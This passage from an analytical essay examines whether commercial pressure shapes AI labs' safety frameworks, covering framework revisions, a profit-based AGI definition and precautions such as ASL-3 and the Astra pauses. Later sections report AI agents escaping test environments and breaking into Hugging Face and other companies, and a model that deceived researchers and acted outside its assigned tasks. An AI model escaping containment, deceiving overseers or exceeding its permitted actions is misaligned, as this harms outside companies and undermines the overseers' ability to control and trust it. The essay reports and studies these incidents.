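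OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk. It now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and it planned to handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether the company's only motive was revenue. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought the change was reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release and its harms are less clear-cut than those of a weapon.

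Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about a similar danger. By December 2025, METR listed harmful manipulation among the risks covered by Google DeepMind's framework. This weakens the argument that such risks are too hard to include, although a company can name a risk without being able to measure it well. Under its new criteria, OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research. No product depends on those risks, so commercial motives can't explain the whole revision.

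Google DeepMind's other changes are hard to classify. Its first framework presented the company as acting first and hoping that others would follow. The February 2025 version described many safeguards as recommendations for the industry, but it also added thresholds for models that might deceive the people overseeing them. Its biological threshold concerned help for people with few resources who wanted to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 covers people with low to medium resources and refers to additional harm "at severe scale". This covers more people, but whether it is stricter depends on what Google DeepMind counts as severe. No public evidence ties these revisions to a model that was about to cross a threshold.

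The record generally fits pressure from competitors better than a wish to get one product past a test. The two are closely related, because a company usually worries about falling behind when it has something to lose.

### AGI defined by profit

Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used commercial value to define a safety threshold, although such thresholds are supposed to be independent of it. OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had a licence to its technology that excluded AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial definition in 2023, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

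Since the definition referred to what the systems could earn, someone would have had to forecast their profits. An accountant can check the assumptions behind a profit forecast, which is harder to do with a claim about outperforming humans. But profit depends on much more than ability, so a dangerous model that nobody could sell would never count as AGI. A system that could bring in $150 billion and cost $60 billion to run would make $90 billion and fall short. If its running costs fell by a quarter, the same system would make $105 billion and count as AGI with no change in its abilities.

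An early declaration would have freed OpenAI from some of its obligations, while a late one would have preserved Microsoft's access, so each company had a reason to check the other's forecast and enough money to do it properly. Safety thresholds seldom get this kind of check. The lab that makes the forecast usually bears the burden if a threshold is crossed, and the people the threshold protects have no part in the decision.

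The companies have since revised the agreement twice. In October 2025, they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and they extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products, including those developed after AGI, until 2032. In April 2026, they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 however far the technology advanced. Both revisions made less money depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy had also reduced the consequences of crossing a threshold, but it still left the company, rather than outsiders, to judge whether one had been crossed.

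### Precautions and what they cost

Labs have also applied safeguards before they were sure they needed them, and have delayed or withheld models. This is evidence against commercial interests distorting their decisions, but its strength depends on what the lab gave up.

| Decision | What the company gave up | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Staff time and some customers' convenience | Launch the model |
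| OpenAI slows development of Astra, August 2026 | Development time and some internal work | Sell GPT-6 Astra from September |
| OpenAI pauses its largest planned reinforcement learning run, August 2026 | Progress on future models | Use the computing power for something else |
| Anthropic keeps a model stronger than Mythos internal, August 2026 | Sales of that model | Use it for research |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An upgrade planned for October | Sell three other new models |

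Anthropic's use of ASL-3 is a good example of a capability forecast helping safety. When the company launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided that the model didn't need ASL-3 but that a near-future one might. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic began preparing the safeguards because of that forecast. They were ready when it launched Opus 4, even though neither the forecast nor the tests were certain. Anthropic applied the higher standard while saying it wasn't sure the model needed it.

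These safeguards include classifiers, programs that block requests or answers that might help someone make a weapon. They sometimes block harmless requests, and staff from many departments had to keep them working and handle customers who wanted exemptions. Anthropic later said that the costs to the company had been reasonable. The launch therefore shows that a lab will take a precaution when it finds the costs reasonable, though the narrower security standard adopted the week before suggests that a lab may narrow a precaution when the costs are too high.

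In December 2025, OpenAI similarly began planning as though new models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025). The company was also strengthening its models for defensive security work, so in this case the precaution and the business plan supported each other.

OpenAI's decisions in August 2026 were more expensive. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Its framework requires safeguards at this level even during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities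 that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These pauses are better evidence than a delayed release because they interrupted work inside the company, where a model can be valuable before it is sold. In this case, the threshold seems to have slowed development of a valuable model.

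But OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July, when its agents escaped during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that both this incident and the early results for Astra had made stronger safeguards more urgent. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September, so the delay can't have lasted much more than seven weeks. A lab short of compute can use the capacity from a paused run to serve paying customers, which may even raise its income for a while. The lasting disadvantage is that its next model arrives later.

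eWeek also reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the time. By the timing test, this is exactly when outsiders should be suspicious, because a valuable model might just have crossed the highest threshold. On the other hand, OpenAI was tightening its internal controls, and it had learned a great deal from a real failure. Comparing the old and new definitions of Critical would help show which mattered more. A definition that Astra no longer met would be difficult to justify unless OpenAI had new evidence about the danger.

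On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*).

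Shelving the model must have disappointed OpenAI, but it was probably not ruinous. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models, Sol and Luna, the week before. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer for an upgrade. An agent that deceives people and opens apps without permission is dangerous, but it is also a bad product. The decision shows that OpenAI has a standard for behaviour that can stop a launch, but it is little evidence of what the company would do with a reliable, profitable model that crossed a capability threshold.

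Keeping a model internal may preserve much of its value. A company whose business plan depends on using AI to improve AI might willingly give up sales of a model that its own researchers could still use. It could also sell the resulting improvements later, in a model it does release. Anthropic's November pause on releasing new advanced models has the same limitation.

Internal models are not necessarily safe either. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, as saying that models inside labs have not necessarily been through much safety testing. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's Claude models broke into three companies during their own tests, without the monitoring that the public versions have. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training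 for the second time in three months. Withholding a model from customers prevents customer misuse, but none of these incidents involved a customer.

### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

Some people suspect that labs exaggerate danger instead of hiding it. When a lab warns that a model could break into well-defended computers, it also tells investors and customers that the model is very good with computers. If this is the main incentive, it will push capability forecasts up. OpenAI's chief executive made this accusation of exaggeration about Mythos Preview in April, and four months later OpenAI issued a similar warning about Astra.

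It is reasonable to suspect that a lab's safety warnings are marketing, since a lab can get attention by calling a model dangerous without showing that it would sell. The phrase "cannot rule out" is especially convenient because it suggests that the model is powerful and the lab is responsible, but is almost impossible to prove wrong. A lab could also cite safety as its reason for dropping a disappointing model, and outsiders who never used the model would struggle to tell.

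Some warnings harm the company too much to be good advertising. OpenAI's admission about Astra triggered duties under its own framework and slowed its work. The break-ins at other companies made both labs look careless and exposed them to legal trouble. The people who maintain widely used software can also check a warning about its vulnerabilities, unlike a vague claim about the future. And a warning can be true even if the company benefits from it.

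A warning is most suspicious when it makes the company look good, requires nothing of it and can't be checked. Broad statements about how soon AI will transform the world often fit this description, but test results for a particular model usually don't, especially if they oblige the company to spend money. This is consistent with the theory of double use, which predicts a split between broad forecasts and estimates near a threshold. An overseer who discounts every warning as hype could miss those that understate the risk.

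### How much a handful of cases can show

Only a few revisions and precautions are well documented, and nearly all of them come from three companies. Small differences in how they are classified can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that companies under commercial pressure relax their rules in 80% of revisions, and that companies that are only learning do so in 50%. Four relaxations in a row would then be about 6.6 times as likely under pressure as under learning. If two of the four were instead classified as neutral or stricter, the record would be about 2.4 times as likely under learning. OpenAI's 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's revisions could reasonably be classified either as relaxations or as neutral or stricter.

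Public events are also a biased sample. Companies announce restraint more readily than pressure, and most people would never hear of a threshold that executives weakened before publishing it. If an assessor quietly gave the company the benefit of the doubt, the text of the policy would not change. Outsiders would also miss a precaution that worked, because nothing would happen. Karnofsky's account is valuable because it describes pressure on assessments that nobody could have seen by comparing versions of the policy, but it is one person's account of one company.
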